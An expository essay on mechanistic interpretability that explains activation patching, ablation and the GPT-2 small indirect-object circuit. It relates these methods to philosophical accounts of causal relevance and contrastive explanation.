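# Finding the Causally Relevant Factors in a Deep Network's Computation

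## A neural network as a causal system

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, through a very large number of simple arithmetic steps. Programmers choose the overall design, but a training procedure sets the numbers inside it, called weights, by adjusting them little by little until the outputs are good. So nobody has written down how the finished network works. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to find out by looking inside trained networks for the parts that cause a given behaviour.

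Someone with a copy of a neural network can read and change every number in its computation, but may still be unable to say which of them explain a particular output. Knowing how a network computes, and how researchers turn that computation into a model of causes and effects, helps explain why.

### The forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. Its basic unit is the neuron, which multiplies each of the numbers it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice of function replaces any negative sum with zero. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. Neurons sit in layers, and in the simplest designs each layer takes the activations of the layer before as its input. Here is a toy network with two inputs, two neurons and one output:

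$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_1-2x_2),\qquad y=2h_1-h_2$$

With inputs 5 and 1, the neurons have activations 6 and 3, and the output is 9.

Language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the next steps in a way that suits the search for causes. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's original vector. Every layer reads the residual stream and adds something to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. The stream does no processing of its own, but it carries information between all the layers.

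Two kinds of component add to the stream. One is the attention head, which moves information between positions. For each position, a head computes a set of proportions over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from those positions, and adds a transformed version of the result to the stream. When the proportion on some token is large, researchers say that the head "attends" to that token. Where a head reads from and what it writes are separate matters, with separate weights. The other kind of component is the MLP, a block of ordinary neurons that works on each position by itself. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer number $\ell$ does this to the stream $x$:

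$$\tilde{x}^{(\ell)} = x^{(\ell)} + \sum_{j} h_{\ell,j}\big(x^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad x^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde{x}^{(\ell)} + m_\ell\big(\tilde{x}^{(\ell)}\big)$$

where $h_{\ell,j}$ is the $j$-th attention head and $m_\ell$ the MLP. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. Exponentiating them and scaling the results to sum to one gives the probabilities of the possible next tokens.

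### Variables, equations and interventions

A structural causal model consists of variables and of equations that give the value of each variable in terms of its immediate causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The gas level equals the knob setting if the gas is connected. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter. The flame determines how well done the meat is if there is meat on the grill. If all these conditions are met and the knob is set to 3, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done.

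An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its usual causes. To set the flame to low, we replace its equation with "Flame = 1", leave all the other equations alone and solve again. The meat is now rare. The knob still stands at 3, because changing the flame affects only things that depend on it. We write this intervention as do(Flame = 1), and the do-operation is central to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causal models. If we draw the system with an arrow from each cause to its effect, the operation deletes the arrows that point into the flame. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) treats this correspondence in formal detail.

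Neural networks fit this mould with no forcing at all. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, stated the point as a proposition with a short proof: every feedforward network, in which activations pass only from earlier layers to later ones, corresponds to a structural causal model. The neurons are the variables and the functions they compute are the equations. In the toy network above, do($h_1 = 1$) strikes out the first equation. The second neuron keeps its activation of 3, and the output falls from 9 to $2 \times 1 - 3 = -1$. The effect of the intervention on this input is the difference between the two outputs:

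$$\text{effect} = y_{\,do(h=\alpha)}(u) - y(u)$$

where $u$ is the input and $\alpha$ the forced value. Here it is $-10$. Averaging over many inputs gives an average effect.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) calls the same operation a "hard intervention" and defines it as replacing a variable's mechanism with a constant function. The theory leaves out probability because a trained network is deterministic, so the same input under the same intervention always gives the same output. A network's code and weights are its equations, whereas an epidemiologist has to infer the equations from patchy data and worry about unmeasured causes.

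### Indirect object identification

The methods are easier to follow with an example. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studies how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, continues the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible next word is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object and John the subject, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). It suits causal work because the answer is a single token and a simple rule solves it: choose the name that is not the subject of the last clause.

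The usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so it is zero when the names are equally probable and negative when "John" is more probable. Anything that raises both logits equally leaves it unchanged. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, the mean logit difference was 3.56. On a single prompt, a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name was more probable than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, though its average probability was 49%, because the model also assigns probability to other continuations.

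Researchers still use the task, long after GPT-2 small stopped being an impressive model. For instance, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) audits the prompts on which the model fails, about one in five by the paper's scoring.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablating a component means removing its contribution to see how the model's output changes. To ablate an attention head, for example, an experimenter runs the model on the Mary-and-John prompt and records the logit difference. She then runs the model on the same prompt again, but replaces the head's output with a fixed value, so everything downstream recomputes from the altered stream. The effect of the ablation is the change in logit difference between the two runs.

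Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they set the head's output to zero. Zero has no special meaning inside a network, and later components may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant background. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the output with its average over other sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". Averaging keeps what those sentences share, such as the fact that a name appears in a certain position, but removes both the name's identity and the repetition that the IOI rule depends on.

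Activation patching is more selective still. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that an activation holds many pieces of information at once (that the text is English, that it is about a shop, that someone is called John) and that ablation disturbs all of them. Patching takes the replacement value from a second prompt that differs from the first in one chosen respect, and so changes only what differs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the procedure as three forward passes. For IOI they are:

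1. The clean run. Run the model on the original prompt and save its activations.
2. The corrupted run. Replace the second "John" with "Mary", giving "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John", so the logit difference, still "Mary" minus "John", should be negative.
3. The patched run. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one head's output with the value saved from the clean run, and let the rest recompute.

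If the patched run swings back towards "Mary", that head's output was carrying something that distinguishes the two prompts. Researchers usually put the result on a scale:

$$\text{patching effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

An effect of zero means the patch did nothing, and one means it fully restored the clean behaviour. For example, if the clean run gives 4, the corrupted run −4 and the patched run 0, the effect is 0.5. Repeating the third step for each head gives a map of the effects across the whole model. The method has hardly changed since then, and *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, uses the same two prompts and three passes.

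One can also patch in the opposite direction, putting corrupted activations into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and they call patching clean activations into the corrupted run denoising. They warn that the two are not symmetric. Denoising tests whether an activation is enough to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether the behaviour can survive without it.

### The circuit found in 2022

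With these tools, Wang and colleagues made what was then, to their knowledge, the largest end-to-end attempt to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model. They looked for a circuit, a subset of the model's components responsible for the task, working backwards from the logits. They mainly used path patching, a finer version of patching in which the change to a head reaches only one chosen destination while the other heads keep their original outputs.

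GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from zero) stood out as pushing the logits directly towards the right name. At the last token of the prompt, they attended mostly to the indirect object, with an average proportion of 0.59. To check that they copy whatever they attend to, the researchers simulated perfect attention to a given name and looked at which tokens the head's output favoured. The name was among the top five in more than 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers therefore called the three heads "name mover heads".

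Path patching found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that explain why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John", so in the normal run these "S-inhibition heads" (S for subject) must steer attention away from it. They in turn depend on heads active at the second "John". Two "duplicate token heads" attend from there to the first "John" and detect the repetition. Two "induction heads" produce the same signal indirectly, through the token after the first "John", with help from "previous token heads" that copy information one position forward. The whole circuit amounts to a three-step algorithm: find the names, discard the repeated one, and output the one that remains.

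In a further patching experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether the S-inhibition heads pass on which name is repeated, where it first occurred, or both. They replaced the four heads' outputs with values from sentences that reversed one or both of these facts. The normal logit difference was 3.55. Reversing only the name information lowered it to 1.77, and reversing only the position information lowered it to −0.99. Reversing both lowered it to −3.16, so the model preferred the wrong name about as strongly as it had preferred the right one. Position evidently matters more than identity, although one would not guess this from the English sentence.

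The full circuit has 26 heads, including some that push against the right answer and some backup heads that take over only when others fail. When the researchers mean-ablated the heads outside it, the circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference. However, they left the MLPs running, and removing all the MLPs after the first layer leaves the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore describes only the attention heads' part in a computation that also depends on the MLPs.

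### Complete access without an explanation

Few other sciences can observe and manipulate what they study as fully as researchers can with a neural network. A neuroscientist records from a small part of a brain and can disturb it only crudely. In an artificial network, according to *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), researchers can perfectly observe the activity of all the units at once, under any experimental condition. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists patching, along with deleting or swapping whole layers, among the interventions "that neuroscientists could only dream of". Geiger and colleagues draw the same contrast between neural networks and systems such as the weather and economies.

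The complete record still does not explain the output. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observed in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that researchers have all the weights and elementary operations of a trained network, yet nobody they knew felt they grasped how it works. For the Mary-and-John prompt, with 14 tokens and 144 heads in the model, the record contains 2,016 head outputs, each of them a vector, in addition to the MLP outputs. Every equation linking them is correct, so printing them all would be a truthful answer to the question "why 'Mary'?" But the output of a head that copies "Mary" would have the same format in that printout as the output of a head that has nothing to do with names, and nothing would mark the first as part of the answer.

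Interventions narrow down the possible explanations of a network's behaviour, but less than their precision suggests. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that an ablation or a patch supports the claim that changing this activation changes the behaviour under the conditions tested, but not, by itself, the claim that one has found *the* mechanism. Each experiment requires choosing a component, a replacement value, a measure and a set of prompts, and being able to carry out the experiment exactly does not help with those choices.

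Researchers disagree about what is missing. Geiger and colleagues want a simple algorithm that is faithful to the opaque details. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the variables that matter are generally not neurons or weights, and that researchers have to posit and discover them much as physicists did subatomic particles. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that many networks have no short explanation. Three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a compact set for Go, and a network trained on the world absorbs the world's detail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the opposite view the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and acknowledge that it is a conjecture. The IOI circuit is some evidence for it, but Wang and colleagues chose the task partly because a simple rule solves it, which made a short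 explanation more likely. Even there, they had to separate the causally relevant heads, the few that account for "Mary", from the many that have mere causal influence, meaning that they could change the output if someone perturbed them strongly enough.

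## Causal influence and causal relevance

Almost any attention head in GPT-2 small has some causal influence on the logit for "Mary", but a head is causally relevant only if it makes a difference, under a stated comparison, to the particular fact someone wants to explain. Philosophers of science needed the same distinction earlier for explanations of ordinary events, and their attempts to define relevance apply fairly directly to networks.

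### True premises that explain nothing

John Jones regularly takes his wife's birth control pills for a year and does not become pregnant. This follows logically from the facts that he took the pills regularly and that no man who does so becomes pregnant, but the pills have nothing to do with it. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, used the case against the philosopher Carl Hempel, who held that explaining an event means deriving it from laws and particular facts, and so showing that one should have expected it. The argument about the pills meets all of Hempel's conditions: correct logic, true premises and at least one law that the derivation needs. So does an example from another philosopher, Henry Kyburg, in which a sample of salt is said to have dissolved in water because someone had cast a dissolving spell on it, and all salt under such a spell dissolves in water.

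Hempel also accepted explanations that make an event very probable without guaranteeing it, and these too can cite irrelevant facts. Almost all colds clear up within a week if the patient takes vitamin C, but almost all do so without it. In *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, Salmon (1989) held that high probability is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation, and that the cited fact must instead change the event's probability. Someone with latent untreated syphilis does not have a high probability of developing paresis, a late complication of the disease. But the probability is considerably higher than for the population at large, so the syphilis helps to explain the paresis of those who develop it.

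Salmon's statistical-relevance model turns this idea into a definition. The question always has the form "why does this $x$, which belongs to class $A$, have property $B$?" The answer divides $A$ into subclasses $C_1,\dots,C_n$, gives the probability of $B$ in each, and places $x$ in one of them:

$$P(B \mid A, C_i) = p_i \;\;(i=1,\dots,n), \qquad p_i \neq p_j \text{ if } i \neq j, \qquad x \in C_k$$

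Each subclass must be homogeneous, meaning that dividing it further doesn't change the probability of $B$ unless the division uses the outcome itself. The requirement that the subclasses' probabilities all differ excludes irrelevant divisions. If $A$ is the class of men, splitting it into those who take the pills and those who don't gives two subclasses with the same probability of pregnancy, zero, so the pills cannot appear in the explanation.

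If $A$ is the class of all adults, the pills do belong in the answer, because they change the probability for women. Ignoring everything else that affects pregnancy, the right division is men, women who take the pills and women who don't. Jones belongs to the subclass of men, which is defined without reference to pills. The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes the general point that a variable is irrelevant if we can change its value without moving to another subclass, and that it may be irrelevant only for certain values of the other variables. A part of a network can likewise matter on some inputs and not on others.

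An obvious worry about the model is that two things can be statistically relevant to each other when neither explains the other. Salmon discusses a theatre company whose leading man and leading lady both fall ill after a meal of spoiled food, with the result that the performance is cancelled. The cancellation raises the probability that both were ill, but it does not explain their illness. Salmon's answer is that the food "screens off" the cancellation. Once we know about the food, the cancellation adds nothing:

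$$P(\text{both ill} \mid \text{food}, \text{cancelled}) = P(\text{both ill} \mid \text{food})$$

This equation is false as it stands, because a cancellation is some evidence of illness even when we know what the actors ate. To make it true, Salmon has to imagine an experimenter who cancels or stages the play regardless of anyone's health. This is effectively an intervention, though he does not call it one. Even then, he was not confident that screening off gave a complete account of relevance.

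### Tracing the process

Hitchcock (1995) recounts in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance* that by 1984 Salmon had decided that statistics alone could not account for explanation, and had turned to physical processes. In this theory, a causal process is one that can carry a mark. If a pitcher scuffs a baseball with sandpaper, the scuff stays on the ball as it flies. A spot of light sweeping across a wall is not a causal process, because a filter in front of one part of the wall dims the spot only there. Two processes interact when they meet and both come away changed, as cars do in a collision. We explain an event by describing the causal processes and interactions that led to it. Salmon later replaced marks with conserved quantities, such as momentum and electric charge, but kept this account of explanation.

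Hitchcock's objection uses a game of pool. A player chalks her cue and strikes the cue ball, leaving a spot of blue chalk on it, and the cue ball knocks the eight ball into the corner pocket. The rolling cue ball carries both the blue spot and the momentum it got from the cue. Either mark is enough to make the ball a causal process, so the theory treats them alike, but only the momentum is relevant to the eight ball's going into the pocket. Appealing to conserved quantities doesn't help, because the ball carries linear momentum, angular momentum and electric charge, and only linear momentum is relevant. Likewise, Jones did swallow the pills and interact with them. Hitchcock argues that relevance holds between properties, whereas a map of processes shows only where objects were and what touched what.

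Salmon (1997), in *Causality and Explanation*, accepted the criticism. He compared his map to a diagram of a telephone network that shows the lines and connections but not the messages. Such a map can still rule out a statistically relevant factor as a cause. For example, a businesswoman sometimes takes the 7:00 bus instead of the 8:00, and on those mornings she finds fresh coffee and a visiting colleague at her office. The early bus is statistically relevant to the coffee, but no process runs from one to the other. Her secretary had arranged the meeting by telephone the day before. Salmon concluded that a causal explanation needs both connecting processes and statistical relevance, and that he had neglected the latter.

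Like the telephone diagram, a transformer's wiring diagram can show that a head in layer 9 has no effect on a head in layer 7, but not which property of a head's output matters to a later head. This is why Wang and colleagues needed a separate patching experiment on the S-inhibition heads.

### A score and a label

A very small example separates influence from relevance. Suppose the last step of a network computes a score from two activations, $a$ and $b$, and then a label:

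$$s = 5a + 0.1b, \qquad \text{label} = \begin{cases}\text{positive} & \text{if } s > 1\\ \text{negative} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

On a certain input, $a$ and $b$ are both 1. Removing an activation means setting it to zero.

| | $a$ | $b$ | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 1 | 1 | 5.1 | positive |
| $b$ removed | 1 | 0 | 5.0 | positive |
| $a$ removed | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | negative |

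Removing $b$ changes the score but leaves the label positive. So $b$ has causal influence on the score, but under this comparison it is irrelevant to the label. Removing $a$ changes both the score and the label. A correct explanation of why the score is exactly 5.1 has to mention $b$, but mentioning $b$ does not help explain why the label is positive.

The verdict applies only to this input. When $a$ is 0.19 and $b$ is 1, the score is 1.05 and the label is positive. Removing $b$ lowers the score to 0.95 and makes the label negative. Changing $b$ from 1 to 0 flips the label exactly when $a$ is above 0.18 and at most 0.2. A researcher who measured only the effect on the score would get 0.1 on every such input and would not learn that $b$ sometimes decides the label.

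### What would change the outcome

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the philosopher James Woodward's definition of causation, on which $C$ causes $E$ if and only if some possible intervention on $C$ would change the value of $E$ or its probability distribution. An intervention is a manipulation of $C$ that affects $E$, if at all, only through $C$. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, give an example of a manipulation that fails this condition. Suppose a plant's height depends on how much water it gets, and someone waters it with a high-pressure hose that damages it. The height changes partly because of the damage, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of water. Overwriting a single activation in a network easily meets the condition, because the weights and the input stay the same and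 any downstream change results from the new value.

For the explanation of a single event, Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, set out the requirements in three parts:

1. A statement that the variable to be explained, $Y$, took the value $y$. The car accelerated.
2. A statement that the explaining variables $X_1,\dots,X_n$ took the values $x_1,\dots,x_n$. The driver pressed the pedal.
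3. A true general claim that if an intervention had set those variables to certain other values, $Y$ would have had a value other than $y$. If the driver had not pressed the pedal, the car would not have accelerated.

The general claim has to hold in the actual circumstances, but it can fail in others, such as when the pedal has come loose from the engine. The birth control pills and the chalk both fail the third requirement. In the case of the pills, no change in how many Jones took would have changed the outcome.

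Woodward's definition is easy to satisfy, though, because a single possible intervention is enough. In the score-and-label network, suppose an experimenter leaves $a$ at 1 and sets $b$ to −40. The score falls to 1 and the label turns negative. So if $b$ can take such a value, it is a cause of the label, even on an input where removing it doesn't change the label. By itself, the definition is closer to causal influence than to causal relevance. To capture relevance to a particular fact, we must also specify which alternative values of $b$ to compare.

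According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake make the well-known objection that if good explanations answer questions about what would have happened had things been different, then the most fine-grained description is always best, because it answers the most such questions. For a network, that description would be the full printout of weights and activations, which explained nothing. Woodward replies that fine detail can be conditionally irrelevant. For example, once we know the score, it makes no difference to the label which values of $a$ and $b$ produced it, so an explanation that cites the score can leave them out without losing anything. This seems right, but it works only when we already have a suitable coarse variable, and Woodward treats the choice of variables as a separate problem.

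### What the outcome needs

Michael Strevens has a different test. Instead of changing a factor and watching the outcome, he deletes it from the description of what happened and checks whether the rest still guarantees the outcome. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, took the idea from John Mackie's theory of 1974, on which $c$ is a cause of $e$ if it is a non-redundant part of some set of true conditions that together entail $e$. In his example, a prince throws a cannonball and breaks a jar. The relevant conditions are roughly these:

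- The prince threw the ball from a certain place with a certain velocity.
- Nothing interfered with its flight.
- The jar stood at a certain spot.
- By the laws of physics, a ball thrown in this way hits a jar at that spot hard enough to break it.

If we delete the throw, the remaining conditions no longer entail that the jar breaks, so the throw was a cause. If we had put "the ball was blue" on the list, we could delete it and the remaining conditions would still entail that the jar breaks. Strevens developed the account largely to deal with backup causes, such as a second thrower waiting in case the prince missed.

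Deleting gravity from the conditions leaves its strength unspecified, whereas ablating it would set its strength to zero. After the deletion, the conditions allow for gravity so strong that the ball drops straight to the floor, so they no longer entail the breakage, and gravity counts as a cause. In the same way, deleting "$b=1$" from the description of the network leaves $b$ free to be anything. If $b$ could be −100, then $a=1$ no longer guarantees a positive label, and $b$ is not redundant. If $b$ comes from a neuron that replaces negative sums with zero, then $a=1$ guarantees a score of at least 5, and $b$ is redundant. Strevens's test is therefore stricter than ablation, since it covers every value $b$ could have had, not just zero.

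The result also depends on how we describe the outcome. Strevens distinguishes the fact that the jar broke from the concrete event of its breaking, with every shard on its exact path. Anything that physically influences the concrete event, even a bystander's gravitational pull, is normally needed to entail it. The jar would still have broken without the bystander, but in a very slightly different way. The exact score of 5.1 is like the concrete event, and the positive label like the fact that the jar broke.

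In his later book *Depth* (2008), Strevens made this into a general procedure for explanation. It starts with causal influences, which he expects fundamental physics to supply, and premises that entail the event by a derivation that mirrors the causal process. One then removes every premise the derivation doesn't need and replaces the others with weaker ones that still suffice. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that the result is an "explanatory kernel" consisting only of difference-makers, chosen for its generality, cohesion and accuracy. In the network with no negative activations, the procedure deletes $b$ and weakens "$a=1$" to "$a>0.2$". The label is positive because $a$ was above 0.2, so neither $b$ nor the exact value of $a$ is relevant.

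But premises can be weakened too far. "Either a rock or a sonic boom struck the window" entails that the window broke just as well as "a rock struck the window" does, but the disjunction is a poor explanation. Strevens rules it out by requiring cohesion, which means that the different ways in which the premises could be true must be close neighbours in terms of fundamental physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports complaints that this requirement is vague and that it ranks too low some explanations that scientists accept. Ecologists, for example, apply the same equations to any predator and its prey, although lions hunting zebras and spiders catching flies have little in common physically. Strevens replies that scientists often take part of the story for granted, as a black box, and explain the rest, so the cohesion requirement does not apply to what is in the box. He grants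 that opening the box would give a deeper explanation. Cohesion is harder to apply to networks, because they have no obvious counterpart to fundamental physics that would determine which patterns of activation count as neighbours.

### Any part of the causal history

David Lewis set a much weaker requirement in *Causal Explanation* (1986). He proposed that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, meaning the events it depended on, directly or through a chain of other events. A car crash may have an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner in its history, and mentioning any of them gives some explanation of the crash. The pills and the chalk are excluded because what happened to Jones and where the eight ball went did not depend on them. Anything in the history can be part of an explanation, however remote or uninteresting.

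On Lewis's account, the complete explanation of a network's output is the record of everything the output depended on, and "somebody switched the computer on" is a partial explanation. A natural objection is that a theory of explanation should rank both of these below "the name mover heads copied it from the prompt". Hitchcock and Woodward make a version of this objection, arguing that Lewis has no adequate account of what makes some explanations deep and others shallow. Lewis had already allowed that information can be explanatory and still disappoint the person who asked, because there is too little of it, because she already knew it, or because it concerns a part of the causal history that doesn't interest her. This seems accurate as a description of how people talk, but it is less useful for research on networks, where the person asking usually doesn't know which part of the history should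 interest her.

### Choosing "the" cause

People explaining an event rarely list everything that caused it. When a barn burns down after someone drops a cigarette in the hay, they say the cigarette caused the fire, although the fire also needed the hay and oxygen. John Stuart Mill thought that, strictly speaking, the real cause is all of these conditions together and we have no right to single one out. Germund Hesslow's *The Problem of Causal Selection* (1988) disagrees, arguing that people who ask for "the" cause have a comparison in mind, even if they don't mention it. For example, they want to know why the barn burned today and not yesterday. The hay and oxygen were there on both days, so only the cigarette explains the difference. The answer would be the hay if they were comparing the barn with a concrete yard where someone dropped a cigarette and nothing happened. Philosophers call such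 explanations contrastive.

Hesslow argues that people's interests determine only which question they are asking. Once they have fixed the comparison, whether the cigarette accounts for the difference is a matter of fact. This answers the objection that causes become a matter of taste if they depend on the comparison each person has in mind.

The same is true of the network. Take the input on which $a$ is 0.19, $b$ is 1 and the label is positive. If we compare it with an input on which $a$ is 0.19 and $b$ is 0, the labels differ because of $b$, even though $a$ contributes 0.95 of the first input's score of 1.05. If we compare it with an input on which $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1, the labels differ because of $a$.

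## Relevance depends on the comparison

### Why this rather than that?

The question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" means different things depending on which word we stress. If we stress "apple", we want to know why Adam didn't eat some other fruit, and "because he was hungry" is no help. If we stress "eat", we may want to know why he didn't hand the apple back to Eve, and his hunger is a good answer. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, used the example to argue that a why-question has three parts:

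$$Q = \langle P_k,\; X,\; R \rangle$$

$P_k$ is the fact we want to explain. $X$ is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the fact itself. $R$ is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of thing counts as an answer, such as an earlier event or a motive. An answer has the form "$P_k$, in contrast to the rest of $X$, because $A$". For the answer to be true, $P_k$ and $A$ must be true, the other members of $X$ must be false, and $A$ must stand in relation $R$ to the fact and its alternatives.

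The contrast class clears up a puzzle about Salmon's example of syphilis and paresis. A man's syphilis explains why he has paresis and his brothers don't, but it doesn't explain why he is the only member of his country club with paresis if every member has had untreated syphilis.

Lewis proposed that to explain a contrast, a factor must be something that caused what happened and would not have caused the alternative, had the alternative happened. In his example, he went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash invited him. The philosopher Peter Lipton objected in *Making a Difference* that Monash's invitation would pass this test even if Oxford had invited him too, in which case it would not explain his choice. Lipton therefore required an actual difference between the two sides of the contrast, meaning a cause on one side with nothing corresponding to it on the other.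 He admitted that "corresponding" is hard to define and that real cases usually differ in several ways at once.

Lipton also thought that we would ideally compare Smith, who has paresis, with himself in a world where he stayed healthy, and that comparing him with Jones, who doesn't have it, is a substitute. Nobody can make the ideal comparison with a patient, but a researcher can come close with a network by running the same prompt again with one activation changed. Lewis thought that some why-questions involve no contrast, though *Explanation's Many Contrasts* notes that we can rephrase even the bare question about Adam as a contrast. An experiment on a network always involves a contrast, because the researcher has to replace the activation with some other value.

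### One activation, three effects

Suppose that on a certain prompt an activation is 3 and feeds the output with a weight of 1. Its average over a reference set of prompts is 2.8, and on a contrasting prompt it is −1. If we replace it with a value $r$ and leave everything else alone, the output falls by

$$\text{effect}(r) = 1 \times (3 - r)$$

| Replacement | $r$ | Effect | Question it answers |
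|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 3 | How much does the activation add to the output? |
| Average | 2.8 | 0.2 | How much does the output depend on this activation's departure from its usual value? |
| Contrasting prompt | −1 | 4 | How much of the difference between the two prompts' outputs comes through this activation? |

A researcher who ranked activations by mean ablation might discard this one as negligible, while another who used patching might rank it first, without either making a mistake.

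*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, relates the two kinds of ablation by splitting a head's output into its average and the variation around that average. If the output is 3 and the average is 2.8, the variation is 0.2. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only the variation. The constant 2.8 belongs in the explanation if we want to know why the output is high at all, but not if we want to know why it is higher than on other prompts.

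Resample ablation takes the replacement from a randomly chosen prompt and repeats the experiment many times. In this example the average effect is again 0.2, but an average can hide large individual changes. Suppose half of the reference prompts give 6.6 and the other half −1, which still makes the average 2.8. Resampling then raises the output by 3.6 half the time and lowers it by 4 the other half. These changes average out to a drop of 0.2, but their average size is 3.8. Mean ablation shows only the 0.2, so it almost misses that the activation works like a switch.

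### Values the network never produces

In the switch example, none of the reference prompts produces the value 2.8. Such values can mislead, because later components may respond to them in ways they never do on real inputs. For example, suppose another activation, $g$, lies between 2 and 4 on every real prompt, and a later neuron computes $\max(0, 1-g)$ and feeds the network's output with a weight of −10. This neuron outputs 0 on every real prompt, but setting $g$ to zero makes it output 1, which lowers the network's output by 10. The experiment correctly measures the effect of the intervention, but this drop doesn't help explain the network's output on any real prompt.

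Zhang and Nanda found signs of the problem in 2023, when they compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds large random noise to the vectors of the key tokens, and the other swaps in a similar phrase, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". An earlier study had used noise to find where GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, recalls facts, and found that restoring the MLPs in the early-middle layers helped most. Zhang and Nanda reproduced a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but it hardly stood out when they swapped phrases. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped phrases.

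On the IOI task, noise made one of the duplicate token heads look harmful, although the head helps on normal prompts. The head receives the noisy vectors directly, and it largely stopped attending to the repeated name as it usually does. Zhang and Nanda called this evidence tentative, and on some arithmetic tasks swapping gave the sharper peak. They still recommended swapping because it produces prompts of a kind the model normally handles.

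The choice of comparison doesn't always change which component ranks first. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the same component ranked first among 24 groups in GPT-2 small on a factual recall task, whether the comparison used zeros, averages or swapped values. But that component was the first MLP, which Zhang and Nanda point out has a large effect on GPT-2's output whatever the task. Agreement about components in the middle of the ranking would be stronger evidence that the choice matters little.

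### The measure supplies an alternative too

The logit difference in the IOI task is a contrast in van Fraassen's sense, because it compares "Mary" with "John". The probability of "Mary" compares it with every other token. A head that raised the logits of all names equally would have no effect on the logit difference, but it would make "Mary" more probable at the expense of words like "the". The head would therefore be relevant to why the model outputs a name, but not to which name it outputs.

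Probability also shrinks some effects and magnifies others. If the two names were the only possible tokens, lowering the logit difference from 6 to 4 would take the probability of "Mary" from 99.8% to 98.2%. Lowering it by the same amount from 1 to −1 would take the probability from 73% to 27%. Zhang and Nanda measured each head's effect over 500 IOI prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. With swapped names, they detected both of the main heads that push against the right answer when they used the logit difference, but only one when they used probability. With either measure, they detected at most one of the three name movers that path patching had revealed.

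Even the number of relevant components depends on the measure. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) counted the neurons and attention channels behind a single next-token prediction in 18 models. The count was between 3,000 and 200,000 when he measured contributions by size, ignoring sign, but only dozens when he measured them against the net contribution left after opposing contributions cancelled. In the model he studied most closely, which has the GPT-2 small architecture, 53 components carried 90% of the net contribution. Removing a particular 13 of them changed the prediction, and 8 were enough to produce it when everything else at that position was set to zero. A claim that eight components explain the prediction should therefore state that the rest were set to zero.

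### What the prompts have in common

Activation patching can find only components that respond differently to the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates the ones that represent the language. With "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching finds whatever distinguishes the two politicians. It misses a component that detects a question about political leaders, even if the model needs it to answer, because that component does the same thing on both prompts.

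Studying a whole behaviour requires many prompts, and a badly chosen set can make distinct mechanisms look like one. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), standard methods returned a single circuit from a dataset that mixed two tasks, although the model used a different mechanism for each. The paper proposes grouping the prompts by how the model processes them and looking for a circuit in each group.

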